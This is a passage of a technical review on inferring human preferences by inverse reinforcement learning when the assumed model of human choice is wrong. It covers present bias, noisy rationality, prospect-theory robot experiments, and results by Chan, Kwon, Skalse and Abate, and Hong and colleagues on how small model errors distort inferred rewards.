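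The result dates from 1966, when Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. The set may contain more than one value, as it does here if the system treats both β and the gap as unknown. Every pair whose product is 2 then fits equally well, so the choices never identify a single pair, though all the pairs with positive β favour videos. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the theory in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* to models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters. Their main conditions are that the prior gives enough weight to the area around the closest answer and that the model is not too complex for the amount of data.

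The problem does not depend on using Bayes' rule either. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, note that maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, converges to the same closest point. They also show that a Bayesian's stated uncertainty about that point can be badly wrong. In their example, a model assumes the wrong standard deviation for its measurements. If the true standard deviation is ten times the assumed one, an interval meant to contain the closest value 95% of the time contains it only about 16% of the time.

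Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, so the same applies to ratings of language models' answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a case in which raters' state pushes their judgements in a consistent direction. In its example, the chance that they prefer one answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the difference in the two answers' scores under the Bradley-Terry formula. With 100 ratings of the pair, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so random variation hides the shift. With 10,000, it falls to half a point and the shift is unmistakable. More ratings therefore make the reward model learn the bias more reliably.

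#### The answer depends on which choices the system records

One wrong candidate fits the nightly record perfectly, but often none does. Suppose the woman sometimes chooses an evening's activity in advance, booking Tuesday's on Monday. The consequences are then all in the future, so she halves them all, and the course looks better by 1.5. She picks videos in only 5% of these advance choices, compared with 88% of her same-night choices. No single gap predicts both percentages, so the closest one matches the overall share of videos in the record.

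| Share of choices made on the night | Overall share of videos | Inferred advantage of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | +0.69 |
| 50% | 46% | −0.07 |
| 10% | 13% | −0.95 |

The woman's values and bias are the same in every row, but the system infers that she prefers videos, is nearly indifferent or prefers the course, depending on when she made the recorded choices. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change the answer.

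In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The best-fitting line depends on which part of the curve the data come from. Steinhardt distinguishes this problem from *overfitting*, where a model has so little data that noise drives the estimate. More data fixes overfitting, but a straight line still won't match the curve.

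A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay objects that a capable learner wouldn't keep fitting a line, but would notice the poor fit and try other models, as a scientist does. This is a good objection when the record mixes choices made in advance with choices made on the night, because she chooses videos at plainly different rates in the two cases. It fails for the nightly record alone, where she chooses videos 88% of the time, as noisy rationality predicts, so the learner has no poor fit to notice.

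### Predicting choices and recovering preferences

Steinhardt and Evans's main argument rests on the difference between predicting what someone does and recovering what she values. A system can check its predictions against her behaviour, but nobody can observe her reward function. Training the system only to predict her recorded actions does not directly correct errors in the values it infers.

The recommendation system forecasts tonight's choice as well as anyone could. Its error becomes visible when it has to do something else:

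- **Forecast in a new setting.** Asked what she will book for tomorrow evening, it predicts videos with 88% probability, when the correct figure is 5%.
- **Advise.** If she asks which option is better for her, it recommends videos, which costs her 3 units each time she follows the advice.
- **Act.** If it arranges her evenings to maximise the inferred reward, it chooses videos every night.

On her own, she gets an average of 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 5 ≈ 2.4 units per evening. A system that copied her choices would give her the same. The system that maximises the inferred reward gives her only 2, because it stops her occasional evenings at the course. A system with the right values would give her 5.

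*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this effect for language models. It splits a learned reward into a part that tracks whether people would accept an answer and a part that tracks a spurious feature. The harder the developer optimises for the total, the more the spurious part can determine which answers the model produces. In the paper's two-outcome example, training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the true acceptance rate.

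#### When the wrong model predicts better

Choosing the model that predicts best can favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal and mispredicts two of the days, it scores only 98%. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model will wrongly predict that she carries on with the boring task.

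A real record contains more detail, and some of it is easier to predict with the right background knowledge. For example, someone who knows about a student's exam can better predict which chapters she will reread beforehand. Steinhardt and Evans accept this point but cite a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory implied that models built on grammatical trees should predict text better than models that predict each word from the words before it, but the simpler models were ahead when Steinhardt and Evans were writing. The precedent is only an analogy, but it shows that a realistic mechanism doesn't guarantee better predictions.

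Internet services also mostly have short snapshots of many people, but a long-term plan shows up only in data that follows one person over time. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question different people each week. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Polling more people each week would measure the rise more accurately but would not distinguish these cases. Even services that follow individuals for years record mainly what those people do online, so the data may show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

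#### Predicting well in every situation

Steinhardt proposes a stricter test, which is whether an inference predicts well in many possible situations, including ones that never arose in the data. This would expose the error about the videos, because the woman chooses differently when she decides in advance. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this test can also fail. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. They conclude that standard IRL would not recover his true values even from an infinite series of randomly chosen situations.

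The argument assumes that what Bob values can differ from what he would choose in all those situations. People who accept this usually do so because of what they know about addiction, which is not part of the behavioural record. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving special weight to choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period as one possible way to connect behaviour and values, but they add that turning this into a practical and safe algorithm is still a hard problem.

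### When the harm is small

Some wrong assumptions about errors do little damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper describes a statistician who estimates a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. The estimate still converges to the true curve, as long as the errors average zero at every point. In such problems, a system can therefore get the right answer despite being wrong about the distribution of the errors, but errors that were consistently too high or too low would shift the estimate away from the true curve.

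More data can also help if people's mistakes fade as they learn. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), work on learning from imperfect demonstrators has generally assumed that mistakes come from temporary exploration and clear up with further observation. For example, a new driver may try several routes before settling on the fastest. Present bias does not fade in this way unless experience teaches people to resist it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. Even these people may eventually reveal which option they like best while showing little about how they rank the others, and a system needs that ranking when their favourite is unavailable.

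A persistent bias does limited harm if it rarely changes which option ranks first. In the video example, the ranking flips only if the woman multiplies tomorrow's value by less than 0.625. The factor of 0.5 used here represents a stronger bias than experiments find on average. At 0.750, which is Cheung and colleagues' estimate for non-monetary rewards, videos seem worth 3 and the course 4, so she picks the course 88% of the time. The system then infers that the course is better by 1, so it recommends the right activity but understates the advantage by two thirds. This error matters when the decision depends on the size of the advantage. If having to travel to the course reduced its value to her by 2 units, the system would advise against going, although she would still be 1 unit better off if she went. And because individuals vary around the average, a system that ranks options correctly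 for most users can still rank them wrongly for those with the strongest bias.

The harm is also small when the system only needs to predict or copy what people do. A video service forecasting how many people will stream tonight can predict their choices without knowing their values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) makes the same point about copying how an expert performs a task, where the inferred preferences need not match the expert's real ones. Researchers may still infer a reward function for this purpose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Ng and Russell thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a full policy does. Such a description can be useful even if it misstates what the person wants, as long as the people and situations stay similar to those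 in the data and it is good enough to repeat their choices, mistakes included.

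## Experiments that read biased choices as noisy ones

To measure the error in an inferred reward function, researchers need to know the true one, which they can't look up for a real person. Chan and colleagues, who found that inference can do worse than the prior, therefore simulated people. They chose a reward function, gave it to a simulated person with a known bias, and compared that function with what the system inferred from the person's behaviour.

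### Biases as changes to one equation

A simulated person needs a planner. The rational planner for problems like these repeats a calculation called the *Bellman update*, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

new value of s = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × old value of s′]

Here s′ is a possible next state, r is the reward for moving there, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of that state. The sum averages this over the possible next states, weighted by the *transition probabilities* P, and the maximum picks the action with the best average. The planner starts with all values at zero and repeats the update until they stop changing.

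Chan and colleagues create each bias by altering one part of this equation.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the person does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noise | Often picks the best action but sometimes a worse one |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism; illusion of control | Misjudges how likely good outcomes are, or how reliably her actions work |
| Reward | Prospect theory | Weighs losses differently from gains |
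| Sum of present and future reward | Preference for extremes | Judges a path more by its best moment than by its total |
| Discounting | Myopia; hyperbolic discounting | Ignores or underweights what comes later |

Two of the altered equations show how noise differs from a systematic bias. Write Q(a) for the average that the update computes for action a. Noise replaces the maximum with a weighted average over actions:

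new value of s = Σ P(a) × Q(a), where P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Optimism keeps the maximum and distorts the transition probabilities:

believed P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × old value of s′])

ω sets the strength of the optimism, and a negative ω represents pessimism. Suppose a person's last step wins or loses 1 unit with equal probability. At ω = 1 she believes she will win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 88%, so she values the gamble at 0.76 every time she meets it, although its expected value is 0. Noisy rationality uses the same exponential, but here it applies to outcomes she doesn't control.

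### What counts as worse than not inferring

The simulations used three settings. The most abstract was a set of 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The second was a *gridworld*, a five-by-five board of ice on which the person moves one cell at a time and slips sideways on 20% of moves. Falling into a hole subtracts 10 units of reward. Two cells each hold a reward of 0 to 4 units, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. The third was a motorway merge.

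Chan and colleagues score an inference by its *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system finally gives to the true reward function. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores 0.69, and 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. A system that starts with 64 equally plausible candidates and ignores all behaviour scores ln 64 = 4.16. If it scores more than 4.16 after watching someone, it now gives the true reward function less probability than it did at the start.

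In the example of the evenings of videos, the log loss starts at 0.69, with the two hypotheses at even odds. It worsens to about 49 after ten evenings if the choices are modeled as noisily rational.

Assuming noisy rationality also did great damage in the random decision problems, which, unlike that example, were not built to mislead. Chan and colleagues had the system assume β = 10 for people with various biases, and in some cases the system's inferences were worse than the prior. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between biases under the right model, so whether the system knew about a bias mattered far more than which bias the person had. The driving simulation gave the same result.

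In one gridworld, there is a reward near the bottom and another near the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom reward, so she walks to it. A system that models her as noisily rational assigns that walk a high probability only if the top reward is not much larger than the bottom one, so it infers that it isn't. But she would have walked to the bottom reward however large the top one was, so her choice gives no information about the top reward.

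Log loss depends only on the probability the system assigns to the exact true candidate, so a confident near miss scores as badly as a confident belief in the opposite preferences. A system can therefore score worse than the prior and still give tolerable advice, if the candidate it settles on leads to mostly the same actions as the true one.

### An approximate model of the bias

No one will have an exact model of a real person's biases, so Chan and colleagues also tested approximate ones. When they gave the system the right type of bias with the wrong strength, in many cases it still did better than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it had the type slightly wrong, assuming steep discounting for a simulated person who planned only a few steps ahead, or the other way round.

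The videos example shows why a rough correction can be enough. Suppose the system knows how pleasant each activity is that night, where videos lead by 5 units, and must infer the consequences for tomorrow. Her choices imply that videos feel better by 1 in total, so tomorrow's consequences must feel worse by 4. To estimate their actual size, the system divides that 4 by the weight it thinks she gives to tomorrow.

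| Assumed weight on tomorrow | Inferred total advantage of videos |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 (correct) | −3 |
| 0.4 | −5 |

Any assumed weight below 0.8 puts the course first, so the system can recommend the right activity even if it is badly wrong about her present bias, though it then can't accurately estimate how much better the course is. A weight of 0.9 makes the estimate less wrong but doesn't change the recommendation, so a system that knows the type of bias can still recommend the wrong activity.

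*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) supports this optimism about imperfect models using a bias derived from real demonstrations, though how small the imperfection must be is a separate question.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality does

More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that a system that knows a person's bias exactly can sometimes learn more from her than from someone perfectly rational.

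Noise is the simplest case. A perfectly rational commuter takes the motorway every morning, whether it is better by 1 unit or by 5, so an observer learns which road she prefers but not how strongly. If she is noisily rational and the system knows β, it can infer how much better the motorway is from how often she takes the worse road. Chan and colleagues' proof uses a problem of this form, with one state and two actions. They also construct new environments in which the best policy depends on the size of that difference, so a system that had watched only the rational person could not plan for her.

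Systematic biases can have the same effect. In one gridworld, the larger reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a detour around a hole, while the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person makes the detour in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1, so an observer can infer its value from her route. In another gridworld, a rational person backs away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one, which reveals her preference.

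In the driving task, a driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping to her target speed. The four candidate reward functions differ only in how much she cares about that speed. The simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the system knew how many steps each one planned.

| Measure | Horizon 3 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
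| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained (nats) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred to true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from acting on the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

A prior that treats the four candidate reward functions as equally likely has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. At horizon 7 the log loss is 1.383, so the system learned almost nothing, because the driver merged between the two cars in much the same way under all four reward functions. Drivers with shorter horizons also did this when they cared little about speed, but when they cared a lot, they left the road to overtake the front car, and this bad driving helped the system tell the candidates apart. The scores closely fit this account. If behaviour splits the four candidates into two pairs, the expected log loss is ln 2 = 0.693, almost exactly the figure for horizon 3.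 If it identifies one candidate but leaves the other three indistinguishable, the expected loss is 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.824, the figure for horizon 5.

The last two rows come from a different inference method, which produces a single best estimate. Similarity is 1 when the inferred weights have the same proportions as the true ones. The return is scaled so that 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 is driving straight on at constant speed. From horizon 3 to horizon 7, similarity falls by almost two thirds, but the return falls only from 0.939 to 0.856. The highest return comes at horizon 5, where the system had learned less than at horizon 3. In this task, large differences in how much the system learned about the driver make modest differences to how well it can drive for her. These differences might matter more on another road layout.

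These results don't show that irrational people's preferences are generally easier to infer. Chan and colleagues prove that some biased planner can reveal everything about its preferences while a rational one reveals nothing, but the proof uses a planner designed to be informative, which they call contrived. Some of the biases they studied made inference harder. An approximate model of a bias is often enough to improve on assuming noisy rationality, but they note that using the extra information a bias can provide requires a precise model. They suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them. That would work only if people could keep to the short horizon the robot assumes, which would need testing with real users.

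### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

In a related kind of experiment, researchers fix the rewards and test which model of choice better predicts how real people behave. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared noisy rationality with a version of prospect theory that transforms the rewards and probabilities before applying the same exponential formula.

The researchers first surveyed 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean a late fee. The researchers varied the time available, the information about the light, and the chance that it would turn red, which was 5% or 95%. They set the costs so that stopping was the better choice at 95% and accelerating was better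 at 5%. Most participants stopped in every condition.

Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares of choices, so lower numbers are better. Prospect theory averaged −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. Prospect theory's whole advantage came from the low-risk questions, since the two models did equally well when most people chose the better action. In separate questions where one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias appeared when the options were close in average value.

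In a second experiment, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Fifty people watched videos of both towers and answered online, and a large majority chose the stable one. Prospect theory scored −8.7 on the same accuracy measure, while noisy rationality scored −1.3.

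Prospect theory fits better in that comparison because its model is more flexible, which is little evidence that people choose the way it describes. With two options, the share of people choosing the stable tower is the only number to fit. The prospect-theory model has six adjustable parameters and can match almost any share. Noisy rationality has only β, and, as with the evenings of videos, the closest it can come to a majority for the worse option is an even split, at β = 0. The result is therefore strong evidence against noisy rationality with average points as the reward, but weaker evidence that prospect theory is the right replacement.

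Kwon and colleagues ran a fairer test with two mazes and 17 players. They fitted both models to each player's moves in one maze and then predicted their moves in the other. Prospect theory still predicted better overall, and the difference was statistically significant. The players also lowered their average score by taking a risk in one choice and avoiding a risk in another, so a model with a single adjustment for caution would have been wrong about one of them. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 chose a lower safe reward over a higher one that carried a 5% risk of losing 10 points.

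Better predictions also made the robot more useful. Ten people from Stanford University built towers with the real arm, first in ten practice rounds and then once with each model controlling it. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted they would choose the unstable tower and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. People also tended to prefer working with that robot, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. With ten participants, six of whom had used the robot before, the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

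The robot already knew the points, so the experiment did not test inference of rewards, but it does show a problem that such inference would face. At β = 1 per point, the formula turns a 75% share into an advantage of 1.1 points for the stable tower, which is actually behind by 1. A system that didn't know the points would have to conclude that people value the stable tower more, perhaps because they hate to see cups fall, which may be true of some of them. The choice counts as a mistake here because the researchers had encouraged participants to maximise their points. A household robot would have no such instruction to go by.

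### Newer studies with people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing inference itself. The study recorded 52 people guiding a figure across a simulated road and used existing data from 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It compared a standard method, which assumes that players plan over the full horizon, with a new one, which assumes that they look a limited distance ahead and that this distance changes with the situation. On road maps and traffic scenarios held out for testing, the new method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 62.9%.

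However, Kim and colleagues report that their method and the standard method learned consistent reward functions. People's limited foresight clearly affected what they did, but apparently didn't lead the standard method to very different conclusions about what they wanted. This result is milder than any of Chan and colleagues' worst cases. It is also less certain, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, and players may have cared about things other than the score.

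A smaller experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a bias is present at all. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which ten people held a robot's handle and reached for a target within half a second. On each try the robot either helped or pushed sideways, and participants were told the probability of a push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. They could brace in advance, which took some effort, or relax and hope for help. Five braced more often as a push became more likely, while the other five nearly always braced, even when the probability was 10%.

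In the fitted prospect-theory model, constant bracing came from a penalty for effort close to zero, though it looks like an extreme fear of failure. One participant gave a similar explanation: "I only care about succeeding; the extra effort is not a concern". If so, bracing every time is a sensible choice given an unusual preference. The choices of the two participants who hardly changed their behavior also varied too little for the statistical model to estimate how sensitive they were to risk. Chan and colleagues had the same difficulty with the far-sighted driver. Prospect theory fitted the ten people about as well as an ordinary statistical curve with no psychological assumptions, and its estimates shifted when Lin and colleagues changed the starting values of the fit.

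### How far the simulations carry over

Chan and colleagues wrote their simulated people's biases as equations and chose how strong to make them. Some of these biases are extreme. The optimist who risks the hole has ω = 3.16, at which an even chance of winning or losing 1 unit looks like a 99.8% chance of winning. Measured biases are often much weaker, as the estimates of present bias for money showed, and a weaker bias leaves more rankings intact. Even strong biases did little harm in Shah and colleagues' simulations when the artificial demonstrators didn't also make random slips.

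Biases as strong as those measured in people can mislead a system, at least in simulation. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated people who compared a robot's possible moves through a crowd. Some had the loss aversion and curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and others had stronger versions. One learner assumed that the choices followed expected utility, and another estimated prospect-theory parameters along with the rewards. As comparisons accumulated, the prospect-theory learner chose steadily better moves by the simulated person's own standards, while the expected-utility learner's choices remained worse. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner distorts the reward to explain the choices. For instance, someone who overestimates a small risk of collision would seem to mind collisions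 more than she does. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner needed more data to estimate its extra parameters.

In the small worlds Chan and colleagues used, their system could compute exactly how each biased person would behave, and its list of at most 64 candidate reward functions always included the true one. A system working with real people has neither advantage, so the successes with known biases look like an upper limit. Chan and colleagues present them as an analysis of what is possible and leave a practical algorithm to future work. The failures are harder to attribute to the small worlds, because a larger world gives the system more wrong reward functions to choose from.

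Each simulated person also had only one bias at a time. Real people have several, which can reinforce or offset each other. A present-biased person who is also optimistic about tomorrow may choose as if she had no bias, and correcting only for her present bias would then introduce an error.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) did combine biases in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated drivers decide which objects to pay attention to, weighing the benefit to their plan against mental effort, and then plan as if nothing else were there. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice will cross two icy patches and risk sliding into parked cars. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would have to treat that as noise or as indifference to crashing, and the paper gives evidence that it is not guaranteed to recover such behaviour. Banerjee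 and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different mixtures of three attention biases and estimated all three from 125 drives per driver. The system was given the rewards and had to infer only the biases. It still estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a penalty of 10 units if hit, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a penalty of 100. Parked cars matter so much to a good plan that drivers usually noticed them despite the bias, so their behaviour seldom showed it.

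## How small an error in the human model can ruin the inferred goal

No model of human choice will ever be exact. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that this can happen but argue that it is unlikely in practice.

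### Errors that leave the goal intact

To compare different kinds of error, one needs a definition of harmless misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the planner that the system assumes and g for the planner that the person has. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function R′ that fits her behaviour under the assumed planner, so that

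f(R′) = g(R)

where R is her true reward function. The assumed planner is *robust* to the error if every R′ that satisfies this equation agrees with R. Two side conditions exclude odd cases. The system must also get the right answer when its planner is correct, and the person must never do something that the assumed planner makes impossible.

R′ agrees with R in the weaker sense if both have the same best policies in the environment where the system observed the person. It agrees in the stricter sense if both rank all policies there in the same order.

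| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Noisy rationality | Any error that leaves the best action the most frequent one in every state | A wrong β only |

If a system assumes that a person always chooses perfectly, it treats every action it sees as one of the best. A single worse choice is then enough to make the inferred set of best actions wrong.

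Noisy rationality does much better under the weaker standard. For the woman choosing between videos and an evening course, its guarantee applies if she counts tomorrow at three quarters of its value, but not if she counts it at half, because she then mostly picks videos.

The stricter standard matters when the best option is unavailable. For example, a driver might prefer the motorway to the coast road, and the coast road to a farm track, but take the motorway on 50% of mornings, the coast road on 20% and the track on 30%, because the track's entrance is easier to spot. The system correctly infers that she likes the motorway best, but it ranks the track above the coast road, so it sends her down the track when the motorway closes.

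A wrong β is harmless under both standards if the person has the same β in every state, because it then only stretches or shrinks the inferred values. But suppose a driver is careful at one junction and careless at another, and a wrong turn loses 1 unit of value at both. The system will infer that a mistake is worse at the first junction, so it may misjudge which of two imperfect routes is better. Noisy rationality also assumes a lot about a person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that someone who followed the formula exactly would need perfect estimates of the value of every action.

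### Wrong discount rates

None of the standard planners is robust to a wrong discount rate, even under the weaker standard. Suppose a myopic person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 in two steps, and each step of delay halves a reward's value to her. The later reward is then worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to her, so she takes the 1. An observer who assumes that she chooses perfectly, and that each step multiplies a reward's value by only 0.99, concludes that the later reward times 0.99² is less than 1. The observer therefore infers that the later reward is below about 1.02, although it is really 3.

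The size of this mistake depends on how wrong the assumed discount factor is. The last column of the table shows a noisily rational version of the same person, with β = 1. She sees the early reward as better by 0.25 and takes it 56% of the time.

| Assumed discount factor per step | Upper limit on the later reward if she chooses perfectly | Estimate of the later reward if she chooses noisily |
|---|---|---|
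| 0.50 (correct) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 3.31 | 2.48 |
| 0.60 | 2.78 | 2.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

In this example, the noisy estimate ranks the later reward first at any assumed factor below 0.87, and the error shrinks steadily as the assumption improves. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate guessed that this would hold in general, and that nearly correct parameters would lead to similar behaviour. The following year, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they proved that this is not guaranteed.

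#### Potential shaping

The proof relies on *potential shaping*, a way of changing a reward function without changing anyone's behaviour. Give a person a bonus when she arrives at a place and take it back, with interest, when she leaves. If the interest exactly offsets her discounting, the bonus and the repayment cancel whenever she considers going there, so none of her decisions change. In symbols,

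R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is her discount factor and Φ assigns any number at all to each state. Entering s′ brings a bonus of γ × Φ(s′), and leaving s costs Φ(s).

The cancellation fails for anyone with a different discount factor. Imagine two women who both discount by 0.9 a step. Each can drive straight to work, which is worth 0, or stop at a market on the way. The second woman's reward function is the first's, shaped with Φ = 100 at the market.

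| | Reward on arriving | Reward on leaving | Value of stopping at 0.9 | Value of stopping at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Second woman | 90 | −99 | 0.9 | −8.01 |

The two women stop equally often. If their heavy discounting is a bias and a discount factor of 0.99 reflects what is good for them, only the first should stop. An observer who assumes 0.99 sees the same record for both women and draws the same conclusion, so it must be wrong about one of them.

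Shaping shifts the value of stopping by (0.9 − 0.99) × 100 = −9. If the women discounted by 0.98, the discount error would be only 0.01, but Φ = 1,000 would still shift the value by −10. However small the discount error, some value of Φ shifts the value enough to reverse the advice, and the women's choices put no limit on Φ.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures error in the inferred reward function using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the ranking of policies, such as shaping and overall scale. Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way have a distance of 0, two that rank them in opposite orders have a distance of 1, and unrelated ones are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.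 If two people behave identically but have nearly opposite reward functions, any single reward function inferred from their behavior must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of theirs.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

The same result holds if the system is wrong about what the person thinks her actions will lead to. For example, an overconfident driver might believe that overtaking on a country road succeeds 90% of the time, when it really succeeds only 60%. Success is worth 2 to her and failure −8. She expects an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so overtaking looks good to her, but the true average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2.

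A second driver has the same false belief but enjoys the manoeuvre itself, which is worth 1 to her however it turns out. The two overtake equally often. An observer who assumes that both drivers know the real odds will infer that overtaking is worth 1 on average to each of them, which is right for the second driver but wrong by 3 for the first. The error for the first driver equals the mistake in the probability times the difference in value between the two outcomes, here 0.3 × 10. As with shaping, a smaller mistake causes the same error if the outcomes differ more.

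Skalse and Abate call this change *redistribution* of reward over next states. It can raise the reward for one outcome of an action as long as it lowers the reward for another so that the average stays the same:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′, and P gives the probabilities the person believes. Two reward functions with equal averages under these believed probabilities produce the same behaviour, but their averages under the real probabilities can differ by any amount.

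The error can even reverse a preference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes a grid where moves either always go straight or are slippery. A slippery move is equally likely to go straight, diagonally to one side, or diagonally to the other. Two reward functions can both give an average of 1 for trying to move right when moves are slippery. For example, one might give 1 for all three outcomes, while the other gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. If moves always go straight, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

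### When the observer knows the discounting exactly

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even perfect knowledge of people's discounting can leave too many possible goals open, so measuring it more carefully may not be enough. The paper illustrates present bias with a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

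A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan and so exercises.

A second naive woman likes owning a membership (worth 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no later benefit from it. Like the first, she sees joining as better than not joining by 1, and exercising as worse than going home by 1. With the same β, the two women behave identically, noise included. But without discounting, the first gains 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best to join and stay at home. An observer who knows the exact form and strength of their bias still can't tell which of them to encourage to exercise.

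Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises whenever every sequence of events ends after a limited number of steps and the person's actions affect what happens next, unless hyperbolic and exponential discounting agree on the first step. In these cases, a record of someone who discounts hyperbolically fits reward functions that have different best policies under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate do not determine how much worse the inference becomes if the observer also has the wrong discount function.

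Observing choices in another environment can help distinguish the two women. If the gym offered a contract that bound members to exercise, the first woman would value it at 1 when at home and the second at 0.5, so their choices would begin to differ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity in a related model of noisy choice.

### A bound that shrinks with the error

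Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts she would do given her true reward function. They measure the error in the inferred goal as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, the numbers that define the reward function.

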